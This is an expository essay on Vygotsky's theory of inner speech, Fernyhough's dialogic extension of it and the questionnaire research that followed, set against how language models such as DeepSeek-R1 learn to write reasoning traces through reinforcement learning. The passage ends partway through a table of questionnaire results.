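# Vygotsky's account of inner speech and how language models learn to reason from text

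## How people and language models each come to reason in words

Inner speech is the silent talk that people direct at themselves while they plan, remember or work something out. Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), a Soviet psychologist, was among the first to study it systematically, and he traced it to the conversations of early childhood. Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a page or more of working before they answer a question, with false starts and corrections that read like a person thinking aloud. Several researchers have asked whether Vygotsky's account, or some part of it, also describes how the models learned to do this.

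### Vygotsky's claim

Vygotsky held that children learn to think in words by taking over conversations they first had with other people. An adult helps a child with a task she cannot yet manage alone, by drawing her attention to the right thing or suggesting the next step. The child then begins to help herself in the same way, first aloud and later in silence. This process, which psychologists call internalization, is more than copying because the child ends up doing alone, and in a changed form, what two people did together.

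The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, points to shoe-tying, for which many cultures have nursery rhymes where the loops are rabbit ears and an animal goes under a log. Suppose a father recites such a rhyme while he guides his daughter's fingers. His words are social speech, meaning speech addressed to another person. Some weeks later she recites the rhyme aloud to herself, which is private speech. In time she mutters it, drops most of the words, and finally ties her shoes silently. Whatever remains of the rhyme is now inner speech. Vygotsky's account requires that the words came from someone else, changed as she took them over, and guided her hands.

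### How a language model comes to reason in writing

In pretraining, engineers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

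The text used to pretrain a language model contains a great deal of reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper describing the work, reports that the pretraining text consisted of web pages and e-books with a substantial share of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a large volume of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not sought out, so not all of the reasoning in the text was human.

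After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples that it learns to reproduce. These are typically questions paired with good answers, and they turn a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this is a poor way to teach reasoning, because the answers people write for these examples often leave out reflection and checking. People who write example solutions also tend to leave out their wrong turns.

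A model can also produce written reasoning without further training. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on many problems if the prompt, the text a user supplies, contained a few worked examples or a request to go step by step. This helps partly because each token the model writes joins the text from which it computes the next one, so later steps can use partial results it has already written.

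Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening outputs that earn a reward. For reasoning, the reward comes mostly from correct final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. Nobody needs to write out the reasoning or grade it. The text a model produces before its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is one whose developers trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write such a trace every time. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by skipping fine-tuning and applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It put each question in a short template that specified where the reasoning should go but not what it should contain. The template described an exchange between a user and an assistant, where the assistant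 "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then replies.

### One puzzle through a round of training

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the solver combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a solver given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

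Put that puzzle through DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning. The model receives it sixteen times, and because it selects each token with some randomness, it writes sixteen different attempts. One of them computes 30 + 25 − 3 × 4, gets 43, and stops there. Another also arrives at 43, notes that 43 is not 32, goes on to (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, which makes 23, and then reaches (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Suppose that four of the sixteen end with a correct expression. A checking program gives each of those four a reward of 1 and each of the other twelve a reward of 0. (DeepSeek adds a reward for correct format, but if all sixteen attempts have the right format it cancels out in the next step.)

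The training procedure then scores each attempt against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the four correct attempts more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable, each in proportion to its score. To keep the change small, it caps the credit for any large shift and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 attempts.

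The father in the shoe-tying example corrects his daughter loop by loop, but the checking program in this round judged only the final answer. The attempt in which the model caught its own mistake received credit because its answer was correct, and a lucky guess would have received the same credit. Over thousands of rounds, the model comes to check its own work more often only if the attempts in which it does so end correctly more often.

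If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The base model therefore has to produce a correct attempt now and then before reinforcement learning can work. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation, in which pretraining supplies plausible candidates and reinforcement learning identifies and improves the good ones. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what the base model can already do.

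Reinforcement learning can still produce large gains. In work by Kim and colleagues, a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, went from solving almost no Countdown puzzles to solving about 58% of them after 250 steps. They used an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, whereas DeepSeek uses the group average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, a competition for American school students, and its traces grew longer during training.

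The traces were also hard to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. To fix this in DeepSeek-R1, the version it released for general use, the company first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language. Some of the human manner of R1's traces therefore comes from examples its makers selected, which weakens any argument that the model developed that manner by itself.

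Outside researchers can study a model's reasoning traces only if its developer makes them visible. OpenAI showed users of o1, the reasoning model it released in 2024, a summary instead of the raw trace. Much of the research on traces has therefore relied on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two that Kim and colleagues analyzed. The findings may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

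### The first comparisons

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, credit earlier work in robotics with applying Vygotsky's ideas to machines, including a paper by Dautenhahn and Billard that set his picture of development beside that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. They complain that the AI community lost track of these insights in the following decade. Their paper appeared in June 2022, as did *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, which cites Vygotsky and studies of private speech in children.

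A month later, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to prompted language models. It cites Vygotsky, among others, for the idea that people handle complex relations by thinking in language. The researchers used a language model to plan for robots. As a robot worked, other programs or a person added short reports to the model's prompt, such as which objects were in view and whether the last grasp had succeeded, and the model continued the text with the next step. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put blocks into bowls of the same color. It succeeded 56% of the time when the model received only a list of the objects, and 82% when the running text also tracked which parts of the goal were complete.

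The better-known comparison is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), which opens by observing that people combine action with verbal reasoning, or inner speech. It cites Vygotsky for the theory that such speech serves self-regulation, the directing of one's own attention and action. Its example is a cook who, between steps, reasons that there is no salt and that soy sauce will do. To reproduce this, *ReAct* lets a model write a "thought" at each step as well as act on its surroundings. The thought doesn't change the surroundings, but it becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. This is a fair formal description of what private speech does for the child on the stairs.

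Yao and colleagues mainly used a very large model, PaLM-540B, and did not change its parameters. Annotators wrote out their own thoughts alongside their actions on a handful of tasks, and the model, prompted with these examples, continued in the same manner. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best version of this prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without the thoughts. A prompt modeled on the robot system of Huang and colleagues succeeded in 53%. Yao and colleagues denied that this earlier system had true inner thoughts, since its text only reported the state of the surroundings and what remained to do.

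*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. In its experiments, the performance came from the close similarity between the example problems and the test problems, not from alternating thought and action or from the particular content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt the results. If that is right, the thoughts were not guiding action in the way the analogy with inner speech requires. But similarity cannot fully explain the original result, because Yao and colleagues drew both prompts from the same example tasks and the prompt with thoughts still did much better.

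All of these experiments preceded reasoning models or left them aside. People supplied the private speech ready-made, so the analogy covered what such speech does but little about how it develops. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gave models something closer to a developmental history, because their written reasoning changes with practice. Researchers could then ask about the rest of Vygotsky's account.

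### Three questions and three views

The girl took her words from a social exchange with her father, who fitted what he said to what she did. A base model takes its words from text that people wrote, mostly for other people. That text records a great deal of social life, but nobody in it was talking to the model or responding to its mistakes.

Speech may also change as the learner takes it over. The child's inner speech ends up shorter than her father's rhyme and different in form. A model might reproduce the reasoning in its pretraining text, or reinforcement learning might reshape it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which suggests that the form can shift when nobody constrains it, but not that it shifts in the direction Vygotsky described.

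The rhyme helps the girl mainly because it guides her hands. A reasoning trace might likewise lead the model to its answer, or it might accompany an answer that the model's internal computation had already determined. The argument over ReAct was an early dispute about which of these happens.

The answers to these questions could easily differ, so evidence on one does little to settle the others. A model might draw on a social source and reproduce it unchanged, or its reasoning traces might guide its answers without coming from a social source.

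The three questions concern where the reasoning came from and what it does, so answering yes to all of them would leave open whether the model has experiences. Buckner, for example, doubts that a pure language model, trained only to predict text, could be sentient or count as a rational agent, since it lacks lasting memories and stable goals. He still thinks that such a model could play the part of inner speech within a larger system. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a reasoning trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such a discussion.

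Researchers have given three broad answers to how far the human account applies to language models. The first, closest to the view of Kim and colleagues, is that reasoning models repeat something like the human path, because training that rewards only correct answers brings out an inner dialogue between different perspectives. A more skeptical answer is that models acquire only the written products of human reasoning and miss the conversations in which people learned to reason. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) is near this position. It treats text completion as a good model of "primitive thinking" and holds that language models still need to be taught to think with symbols. (ZPD stands for zone of proximal development, Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.) Colas and colleagues, and Buckner in a different way, think developers would have to build internalization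 into artificial agents, by giving them other people to learn from or by making a language model the inner voice of a system with other faculties. In a recent attempt in this spirit, *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), an agent turns what it observes into a verbal representation and chooses its action based on both.

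## Vygotsky: how talk with others becomes speech for oneself

Vygotsky gave his theory its fullest form in the last chapter of the book English readers mostly know as *Thought and Language*. He dictated the chapter in his final months, while dying of tuberculosis, and the book appeared in 1934, about half a year after his death. Van der Veer and Zavershneva, in *The final chapter of Vygotsky's Thinking and Speech* (2018), describe the book as a collection of loosely connected pieces, most of them from 1929 to 1932. They suspect he assembled it in a hurry because a Soviet decree of January 1934 let established professors earn a doctorate by submitting published books. English translations differ in length and sometimes in detail. For example, *Thinking and Speech* (1934) is fuller than *Thinking and Speaking* (1934), which is abridged.

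### Separate roots

Vygotsky argued that thinking and speaking have separate origins. His clearest example was apes. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had shown in experiments that chimpanzees could work out how to get fruit with a stick. Apes also make sounds rather like those of human speech, but the sounds don't help them solve the problem. Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria, in *The Child and his Behavior* (1930), likewise held that thinking and speech often occur without each other early in development. Infants use their voices before the sounds carry any thought, and they deal with simple practical problems before they can talk. In an earlier chapter of his book, Vygotsky compares thinking and speech to growth curves that cross, run together for a while and part again.

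When the developmental curves of thought and speech join, they produce what Vygotsky calls verbal thinking. He objected to explaining it by studying thought and speech separately. A chemist learns little about why water puts out fire by studying hydrogen, which burns, or oxygen, which keeps other things burning. Vygotsky therefore looked for the smallest unit of verbal thinking that still had the properties of the whole, and he chose word meaning. The word "dog" is a piece of speech, but it covers every dog, so using it with its meaning also involves generalizing, which is an act of thought.

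Vygotsky considered his main discovery to be that word meanings develop as the child grows. In one experiment, researchers told children that in a game a dog would be called "cow". When they asked one child whether such a dog had horns, the child replied that it must have little ones, since it was called cow. The child knew the adult word but still treated the name as one of the animal's features, so learning an adult's words is only the beginning of learning the adult's way of thinking.

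### From two people to one

Vygotsky thought that how thought and speech come together depends on other people. Liu (2020), in *Re-understanding Vygotsky's Psycholinguistics*, quotes his general rule that every function in a child's cultural development "appears twice", first between people and then inside the child. Vygotsky applied the rule to voluntary attention, logical memory and the forming of ideas as well as speech. In the case of attention, a mother points to a bird and says "look", and her son looks. Later he points and says "look" to himself, and later still he can turn his attention to the bird at will.

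Speech follows the same course. A small child first talks with others, using one kind of speech for every purpose. Gradually she begins to direct some of it at herself to get through a task, and this part separates from the speech she uses with other people. Vygotsky calls this process individualization. He opposed the idea that a child begins as a solitary thinker whom other people slowly draw into society.

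The split takes years, and for part of that time the child talks to herself aloud. Vygotsky regarded this private speech as a kind of natural experiment. Nobody can observe inner speech directly, but if private speech is an early stage of it, a researcher can note which features of private speech fade between the ages of three and seven and which grow stronger, then extrapolate from those trends to inner speech. Most of his claims about inner speech depend on that extrapolation.

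### What becomes of private speech

Piaget had studied the same behavior before Vygotsky and named it egocentric speech, mainly because the speaker doesn't try to take the hearer's point of view. He thought it was a symptom of immature thought. In his early theory, a young child's thinking starts out turned in on itself and slowly becomes social through contact with other people. Egocentric speech belongs to the period in between. It accompanies whatever the child is doing without altering it, and it disappears at around seven or eight, once the child has learned to think with others in mind. Vygotsky, borrowing a remark of Liszt's about child prodigies, said that on Piaget's view the whole future of egocentric speech lies in its past.

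The American behaviorist John B. Watson gave a simpler account of how talking to oneself becomes adult thought. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes it as a gradual loss of volume, from speech aloud to a whisper to silent thought. Watson also believed that people learning a bodily skill find every available short cut, and he guessed that silent speech would be shortened in the same way, until a recording of it would be unrecognizable.

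Watson and Vygotsky agreed that inner speech is abbreviated, but Watson thought practice shortened it, while Vygotsky pointed to the change of listener. Vygotsky argued that speech addressed to oneself has a different function from speech addressed to others, and so eventually needs a different form. He also ordered the changes differently from Watson, with function changing first, then form, and finally sound. On his account, a seven-year-old's private speech should already be peculiar in form while it is still audible.

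This also gave him an argument against Piaget. Both men accepted that private speech becomes less frequent between three and seven. But if it is hard to follow because the child is egocentric, as Piaget held, it should become easier to follow as the egocentrism fades. Vygotsky reports the opposite. He writes that private speech hardly differs from speech to others at three, but differs in almost every respect by seven. This makes little sense if private speech is disappearing, but good sense if children are only ceasing to say it aloud. He compares this to a child who stops counting on her fingers but still counts in her head.

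Vygotsky's argument would be strong if he had presented evidence for it. He calls the growing strangeness of children's speech to themselves one of his most important findings, but van der Veer and Zavershneva note that he offers nothing to support it. He gives no transcripts from children of different ages and no measure of how well listeners understood them.

### Words that steer an action

Vygotsky disagreed with Piaget about both what private speech does and what becomes of it. When he and his colleagues made a task harder for a child, the child's private speech increased, which would be odd if the talk only accompanied what the child was doing. He held that private speech begins as a way to express oneself and release tension, and soon becomes a way to find and plan solutions.

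In a 2022 critique of the theory, the philosopher Gregory retells two of Vygotsky's cases. In one, a boy aged five and a half was drawing a streetcar when his pencil point snapped. He pressed harder, made only a colorless groove in the paper, and muttered, "It's broken." He then switched to watercolors and painted a streetcar that had been in an accident. His remark reported something that had already happened, but the new picture followed from it. In the other case, a child who wanted to draw found no blue pencil and said aloud that it didn't matter, since red would look blue if wetted with water. The child then did this, so the words came before the act and contained a plan for it.

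Vygotsky thought the boy's remark could not be a mere by-product of what he was doing. That is too strong, because the broken pencil could have prompted both the remark and the new idea for the picture. The pencil plan is better evidence, since the child works out a substitute in words before touching anything. Older children in the same situations sometimes talked and sometimes went quiet. Vygotsky says that when the quiet ones were asked what they had been thinking about, their answers were much like a younger child's spoken remarks. He concluded that their silent thinking served the same purpose as the younger children's talk.

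### Taking away the audience

Vygotsky knew that none of this would force Piaget to change his mind. He wanted an experiment for which the two theories predicted opposite results, and he found the materials for it in Piaget's own observations. Piaget had noted that children produce egocentric speech around other children but not when alone, assume that the others understand it, and say it out loud, as if to someone, without whispering.

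Piaget's and Vygotsky's accounts of private speech make opposite predictions. If private speech comes from a child's failure to adapt to other people, as Piaget held, it should increase when the child has less contact with them. If it occurs because the child has not yet separated speech for herself from speech for others, as Vygotsky held, it still needs the conditions of ordinary conversation and should dwindle without them. To test this, Vygotsky measured each child's "coefficient of egocentric speech", roughly the share of the child's talk that was egocentric, in a normal group. He then removed one of the three conditions and measured it again.

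Vygotsky placed the child among deaf children, or among children who spoke a foreign language, to remove the child's belief that others understood. He kept everything else the same. In most cases private speech stopped. In the rest, it fell on average to an eighth of its former level.

To rule out group monologue, in which children talk side by side without answering one another, Vygotsky placed the child with strangers, at a table in the corner, or alone in a room. The experimenter left partway through. Private speech fell to about a sixth of its earlier level but seldom stopped entirely.

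To interfere with the child's voice, Vygotsky seated the child in a large hall far from the others, had an orchestra or other noise drown out all the voices, or told the child to whisper. Egocentric speech fell from 5.4 to 1 according to the fuller translation, and from 5 to 1 according to the abridged one. The three methods differed in their effect even more than the ways of isolating the child had.

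By these averages, a child who made 48 private remarks in the ordinary group would make about 6 among the deaf children (though most children made none), 8 in isolation and 9 when nobody could hear properly. Every change reduced both the child's contact with others and her private speech. Vygotsky compares the child with a man at his desk who goes on talking to a visitor behind him, unaware that the visitor has left. To an observer the man is talking to himself, but his speech is social because he believes someone is listening. The child's case is less clear-cut because her remarks already serve her own thinking, though she hasn't yet learned that they need no audience.

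Vygotsky's figures are hard to evaluate. He gives only proportions, without the number of children, their ages or a definition of what counted as egocentric speech, and van der Veer and Zavershneva conclude that the research is difficult to understand or repeat. Some of the results may also have more ordinary explanations. A small child among strangers may be shy and say less of everything. In the noisy room an observer would presumably miss some of the muttering, and Vygotsky doesn't explain how he allowed for that. Egocentric speech fell most when the playmates were deaf or foreign, and this is the best test because the child still had company and could still talk aloud.

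In the 1959 edition of his own book, Piaget dismissed such experiments as irrelevant because by egocentrism he had meant an inability to take another person's viewpoint. He granted that children want others to hear them, but said they fail to grasp that the listener lacks information they have. On this reading, a child could speak to the group, fall silent when the group was deaf, and still be egocentric. The English editor of Vygotsky's chapter on Piaget notes that Vygotsky's criticism concerns Piaget's early work and hardly applies to his later theory.

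Even if the numbers are sound, they are mainly evidence about the origin of private speech. They suggest that it needs an audience, or at least the child's belief in one, and so that it comes from conversation. They don't show that it later turns into inner speech. For that claim, Vygotsky relied on the match between private and inner speech in function and in form, and he spent much of the rest of the chapter describing the match in form.

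### How the words change

The central change is predicativity, which means leaving out what the speaker already has in mind and keeping what is new. The part left out need not be the grammatical subject. Suppose a clock has stopped, someone asks why, and the answer is "The clock fell." The clock was already the topic, so only "fell" is new. If the same sentence answered a question about a crash in the next room, everyone would already know that something had fallen, and "the clock" would be new. Vygotsky calls the new part the psychological predicate.

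People leave out words whenever they can count on each other to supply them. When people at a stop see their bus approaching, someone just says "Coming" instead of "The bus we are waiting for is coming." In the fuller translation, the example is a tram on line B, and "B" is enough.

Vygotsky's most striking example of abbreviated speech is from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Levin, whom Kitty once refused, chalks the initial letters of a question: when she told him it could not be, did she mean never, or only then? She works it out and replies, also in initials, that she could not have answered differently then. By the end he has written only three letters when she finishes the thought for him and writes "yes." Tolstoy had declared his love to his future wife in this way. For contrast, Vygotsky quotes a comic poem about two deaf men arguing before a deaf judge, in which all three speak in full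 sentences without understanding one another.

Two people can say less when they have less to explain to each other. In inner speech, the speaker and listener are the same person and always know the topic, so Vygotsky concludes that it consists entirely of predicates. Writers, by contrast, must spell everything out because the reader is absent. Inner speech also shortens the sounds of words. Vygotsky cites a boy who told the researcher Auguste Lemaître that he thought of the sentence "Les montagnes de la Suisse sont belles" as the initials L m d l S s b, with a vague outline of mountains.

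Once the grammar and sounds of inner speech have shrunk, it depends more on the meanings of words. Vygotsky names three further changes and illustrates each with examples from ordinary language or literature.

Vygotsky argued that the sense of a word matters more in inner speech than its meaning, a distinction he took from the French psychologist Frédéric Paulhan. The meaning is the stable part that a dictionary records, while the sense is everything the word brings to mind for a particular person in a particular context. In Krylov's fable of the dragonfly and the ant, the closing words tell the dragonfly to go and dance. "Dance" keeps its dictionary meaning, but in the story it also means "perish." In an everyday example from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, the word "interview" refers to an appointment, but for someone who says it inwardly it may also carry worry, hope and the need to prepare.

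Words also run together in inner speech. German has long nouns made of shorter ones, and Vygotsky describes a word in Delaware, a Native American language, that combines "obtain", "boat" and "us" and is used to challenge an enemy to cross the river. He says children fuse words like this more and more as their private speech comes closer to inner speech, but he gives no example from a child.

Finally, a word can take on the sense of the words around it. Gogol's title *Dead Souls* at first refers to serfs who have died but can still be traded because they remain on the official lists. By the end of the book it also describes the living characters, who are spiritually dead. A reader has to read the whole novel to understand everything the title means. Vygotsky thought that a single word of inner speech could hold as much meaning and need as much explaining to anyone else.

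This is why he denied that people could turn inner speech into ordinary speech just by saying it aloud. In a notebook passage that *Thinking with the Rain* (2021) reproduces, he compares thought turning into spoken words to a cloud turning into rain. He compares inner speech to evaporation, in which the word "dies" and gives rise to a thought. Charles Fernyhough later treated this wordless extreme as only one form of inner speech, alongside a fuller form that keeps the turns of a conversation. Vygotsky was ambiguous about whether inner speech has such turns. He classed it with writing as a kind of monologue, but a few pages later he wrote of "our inner dialogue".

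Much of this part of the chapter comes from an essay on dialogue by the linguist Lev Yakubinsky (1923). Van der Veer and Zavershneva found that Vygotsky paraphrased the essay for eight pages and copied from it word for word between 15 and 25 times, without quotation marks. The example of Kitty and Levin and the exchanges with one-word answers also came from it. Van der Veer and Zavershneva think the most likely explanation is that Vygotsky's editors removed the quotation marks after his death, when they couldn't trace the page numbers.

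Yakubinsky was writing about conversations between two people, so the examples Vygotsky borrowed from him show how talk gets shorter when the speakers share a great deal. Vygotsky had promised to work out the properties of inner speech from children's private speech, but he mostly reasons from conversation instead. He argues that if shared knowledge shortens talk, and a person shares everything with herself, then inner speech must be the shortest talk of all. This is a good reason to expect predicativity, but it doesn't show how often people's inner speech is really like that, and Vygotsky had almost no direct observations of it.

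### Gregory's objection, and what survives it

Gregory looked for the evidence behind Vygotsky's claim that private speech and inner speech are alike. Vygotsky says that adults who think aloud while solving a problem sound strikingly like young children talking to themselves, and he refers to an experiment by Watson without giving a reference. The most likely source is a passage in Watson's 1919 textbook. Watson observes there that some adults move their lips or talk while they read and think, and he makes the guess about short cuts, but he describes no experiment and doesn't compare adults with children.

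Vygotsky claims that older children's silent thinking serves the same purpose as younger children's talk, citing a paper he wrote with Luria in 1930. The paper is barely longer than a page, and it doesn't give the children's ages or mention anyone asking the quiet ones what they were thinking. Vygotsky says elsewhere that he had described the experiments in detail, but he doesn't say where. Gregory limits this complaint to the English version of the book. For now, the evidence is weaker than the claim's confident wording suggests, though an unknown Russian report may yet turn up.

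Gregory's main objection would hold even if all the evidence were good. Vygotsky argues that because private speech declines as inner speech appears, and the two have the same form and function, the best explanation is that inner speech is private speech that has gone "underground". Gregory thinks this combines two claims: that inner speech replaces private speech as the child grows, and that it is still actual speech, only silent. Someone could accept the first claim but hold that inner speech is imagined speech, a mental image of how talking sounds. Imagining speech is different from speaking silently, just as imagining swimming is different from swimming. A girl who once recited a rhyme while tying her shoelaces may now only imagine reciting it. Private speech would still decline at the same age, and the imagined words could still be abbreviated and help her tie the knot. Since the observations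 fit both views equally well, they can't establish Vygotsky's.

The objection is correct, but it applies less well to the final chapter than to the second, on which Gregory mainly draws. He describes Vygotsky as holding that speech does not change fundamentally when it goes inward. In the final chapter, however, Vygotsky argues that its form changes so much that inner speech has its own grammar, and he rejects the idea that inner speech is speech without sound. He writes that the child learns to work with the image of a word instead of the word itself, which is close to the view that inner speech is imagined speech. He does maintain that inner speech "still remains speech", but he gives no argument for this against the rival view. Gregory is really arguing against the later philosophers who took Vygotsky's theory as a reason to believe that inner speech is literally speech.

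Gregory's rival view is less of a challenge to Vygotsky's developmental claims. Even if inner speech is imagined speaking, it still has a social origin, because a child must learn to speak from other people before she can imagine speaking. It could also still be used in planning, because imagined words could steer an action just as well as silently spoken ones. Gregory grants that later studies of children have generally supported Vygotsky's account of how private speech rises, declines and gives way to quieter forms, though with more variation than Vygotsky allowed for.

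Vygotsky's claims about the form of inner speech have the least evidence. Nobody can check the finding that private speech becomes less like ordinary speech between the ages of three and seven, and his examples of abbreviation come from novels and conversations at bus stops. These claims are also the most distinctive part of his theory. Piaget and Watson could each have accepted that children talk to themselves less as they grow, but only Vygotsky tried to work out in detail what form speech would take when there was nobody else to explain things to.

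## Fernyhough: thinking as dialogue between points of view

Vygotsky left it unclear whether inner speech is a monologue or a conversation. Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, argued in 1996 that it is a conversation. He built this view into a scheme of development in *Alien voices and inner dialogue* (2004) and returned to it in a 2009 chapter, *Dialogic thinking*.

Fernyhough starts from a point Vygotsky had already accepted, that a child takes over exchanges from her elders. In an exchange, one person makes a suggestion and another asks why or raises a difficulty. Fernyhough holds that these different sides survive the shortening Vygotsky described, even when most of the words have gone. An adult who thinks something over in words can therefore hold several perspectives on it and set them against each other, because she once did so with other people.

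### What makes a thought dialogic

Some inner speech is obviously a conversation. For example, a woman rehearsing a job interview may hear the interviewer's questions as well as her own answers. But Fernyhough's claim also covers thinking in which the thinker hears no second voice, and the word "dialogic" needs explaining in those cases.

*The ConDialInt Model* (2019), a study of inner speech by researchers in Grenoble and Lyon, borrows a distinction from French linguistics. Discourse is dialogal if two speakers take part in it, and dialogic if two points of view meet in it. A lawyer alone in her office might say, "The contract looks valid, but he signed it under pressure, so would a judge enforce it?" She is the only speaker, but the second half of her sentence challenges the first. Two football fans who agree that the referee made a bad call are two speakers with a single point of view.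 Fernyhough claims that verbal thinking is dialogic, whether or not it is also dialogal. The Grenoble and Lyon researchers accept that people can entertain several perspectives inwardly, but they class a silent soliloquy as monologal in form.

A thought is dialogic when the thinker takes more than one perspective on the same matter and lets one influence another. The perspectives need not belong to particular people. *Inner Speech and Clarity of Self-Concept in Thought Disorder and Auditory-Verbal Hallucinations* (de Sousa, Sellwood and colleagues, 2016) uses Fernyhough's view alongside a related one, dialogical self theory, which treats the self as a kind of society of positions. One man might consider a move abroad both as a husband and as a jazz lover, and reach different conclusions.

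If the definition is this loose, the claim could be true of all deliberation and so not very interesting. A shopper who compares two checkout lines weighs alternatives without taking up anybody's point of view. Fernyhough's claim has to include how this kind of thinking develops if it is to mean more than that people consider alternatives. On that account, people learn to take the opposing side by talking with others, and their verbal thinking should still show signs of that origin, such as turn-taking, other people's voices, or the kind of mental work people do to understand one another.

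### From external dialogue to condensed inner speech

Fernyhough's 2004 scheme has four levels, and a child reaches them in order.

Level 1 is external dialogue, the ordinary exchanges between a child and her caregivers. At level 2, private speech, the child carries on these dialogues by herself, asking and answering her own questions, at first aloud and later under her breath. Level 3, expanded inner speech, is silent but still goes back and forth like a conversation.

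At level 4, condensed inner speech, the shortening that Vygotsky described is complete and few features of spoken language remain. Fernyhough uses Vygotsky's phrase for this, "thinking in pure meanings", and describes what is left as an interplay between "alternate perspectives on reality". Alderson-Day and Fernyhough add that these perspectives are all present at once. The dialogue therefore no longer has turns or sentences, only different points of view.

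Children develop through these levels, but adults can also move between them at any time. Condensed inner speech is the default in Fernyhough's model. Under stress, or when a problem is hard, people return to expanded inner speech (re-expansion) or start talking to themselves aloud (re-externalization). This fits Vygotsky's observation that children talked to themselves more when he made a task harder.

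*The ConDialInt Model* offers a possible explanation for why the condensed form would be the default. To say something aloud, a speaker has to settle on a message, find words and grammar for it, plan the movements of the mouth, and then make them. The paper suggests that people can break off this process at different points. If they stop once the message is settled, the inner speech is condensed, and if they go as far as planning the movements, they hear an inner voice. Stopping early saves work, and little is lost because the only listener already knows what the speaker means. But an inner voice makes a thought easier to attend to, which would explain why people make the extra effort on hard problems.

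### One decision at four levels

Suppose a boy wants to walk across a frozen pond, and his grandfather asks what the ice looks like at the edge. The boy says it's wet. His grandfather asks what will happen if he steps there. The boy says he'll get his feet soaked, but adds that the ice was hard yesterday. His grandfather replies that yesterday was colder, and they take the path around the pond. In this external dialogue, the boy contributes the wish to cross and some of the facts, and his grandfather contributes the doubt.

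The next winter the boy comes to the pond alone. "Can I go on it?" he says aloud. "What's the edge like? Wet. It was hard yesterday, though. No, it's wet." He now asks the grandfather's question as well as answering it, so this is private speech in Fernyhough's sense. A few years later he has much the same exchange silently. He still asks himself a question and answers it, so this is expanded inner speech.

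As an adult, he passes the pond every morning on his way to the station. He glances at the edge, perhaps thinks "wet", and stays on the path. If Fernyhough is right, that one word, or even less than a word, contains both the attraction of the short cut and the objection to it. One morning he is late, and crossing the pond would save him ten minutes. He slows down and thinks in full sentences again: the ice held on Tuesday, but it's been above freezing since, and what about the edge? His inner speech has re-expanded, and if he mutters the last part, he has also re-externalized some of it.

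The condensed stage is the hardest to confirm. If a man avoids wet ice, an observer can't tell whether he silently weighed two perspectives or just learned to avoid it. If asked, he could give the case for and against crossing, but he might be working it out on the spot. The claim that condensed inner speech is still dialogic is the boldest part of Fernyhough's model, and most available methods can only study expanded inner speech.

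### What people report about their inner speech

Simon McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough published the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire in 2011. It consists of 18 statements based largely on Vygotsky's theory, and respondents rate how well each one applies to them. The statements cover four features: whether inner speech resembles a conversation, whether it is condensed, whether it includes other people's voices, and whether respondents use it to judge or motivate themselves. In studies of students, more than 75% endorsed the statements about dialogue.

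Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018), in *The varieties of inner speech questionnaire*, revised the original questionnaire. They wrote 17 new statements and replaced the agreement scale with one running from "never" to "all the time". They gave all 35 statements to people recruited mostly through the *Guardian* newspaper's website, social media and a book festival, and analyzed 1,472 of the responses. Using a statistical procedure that groups statements people tend to answer alike, they kept 26 statements in five groups. Four groups matched the original features, and the fifth covered encouraging or calming oneself. People answered the statements within each group consistently (reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), and the grouping was an acceptable fit for a second sample of 377 people recruited at universities.

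The answers in the second sample look quite different for dialogue and for condensation. Adding up the seven options gives the following shares of all answers:

| Feature | Never to rarely | Sometimes | Often to all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogic | 28.9% | 24.6% | 46.5% |
| Condensed | 56.8% | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Other people's voices | 77.8% | 12.9% | 9.3% |

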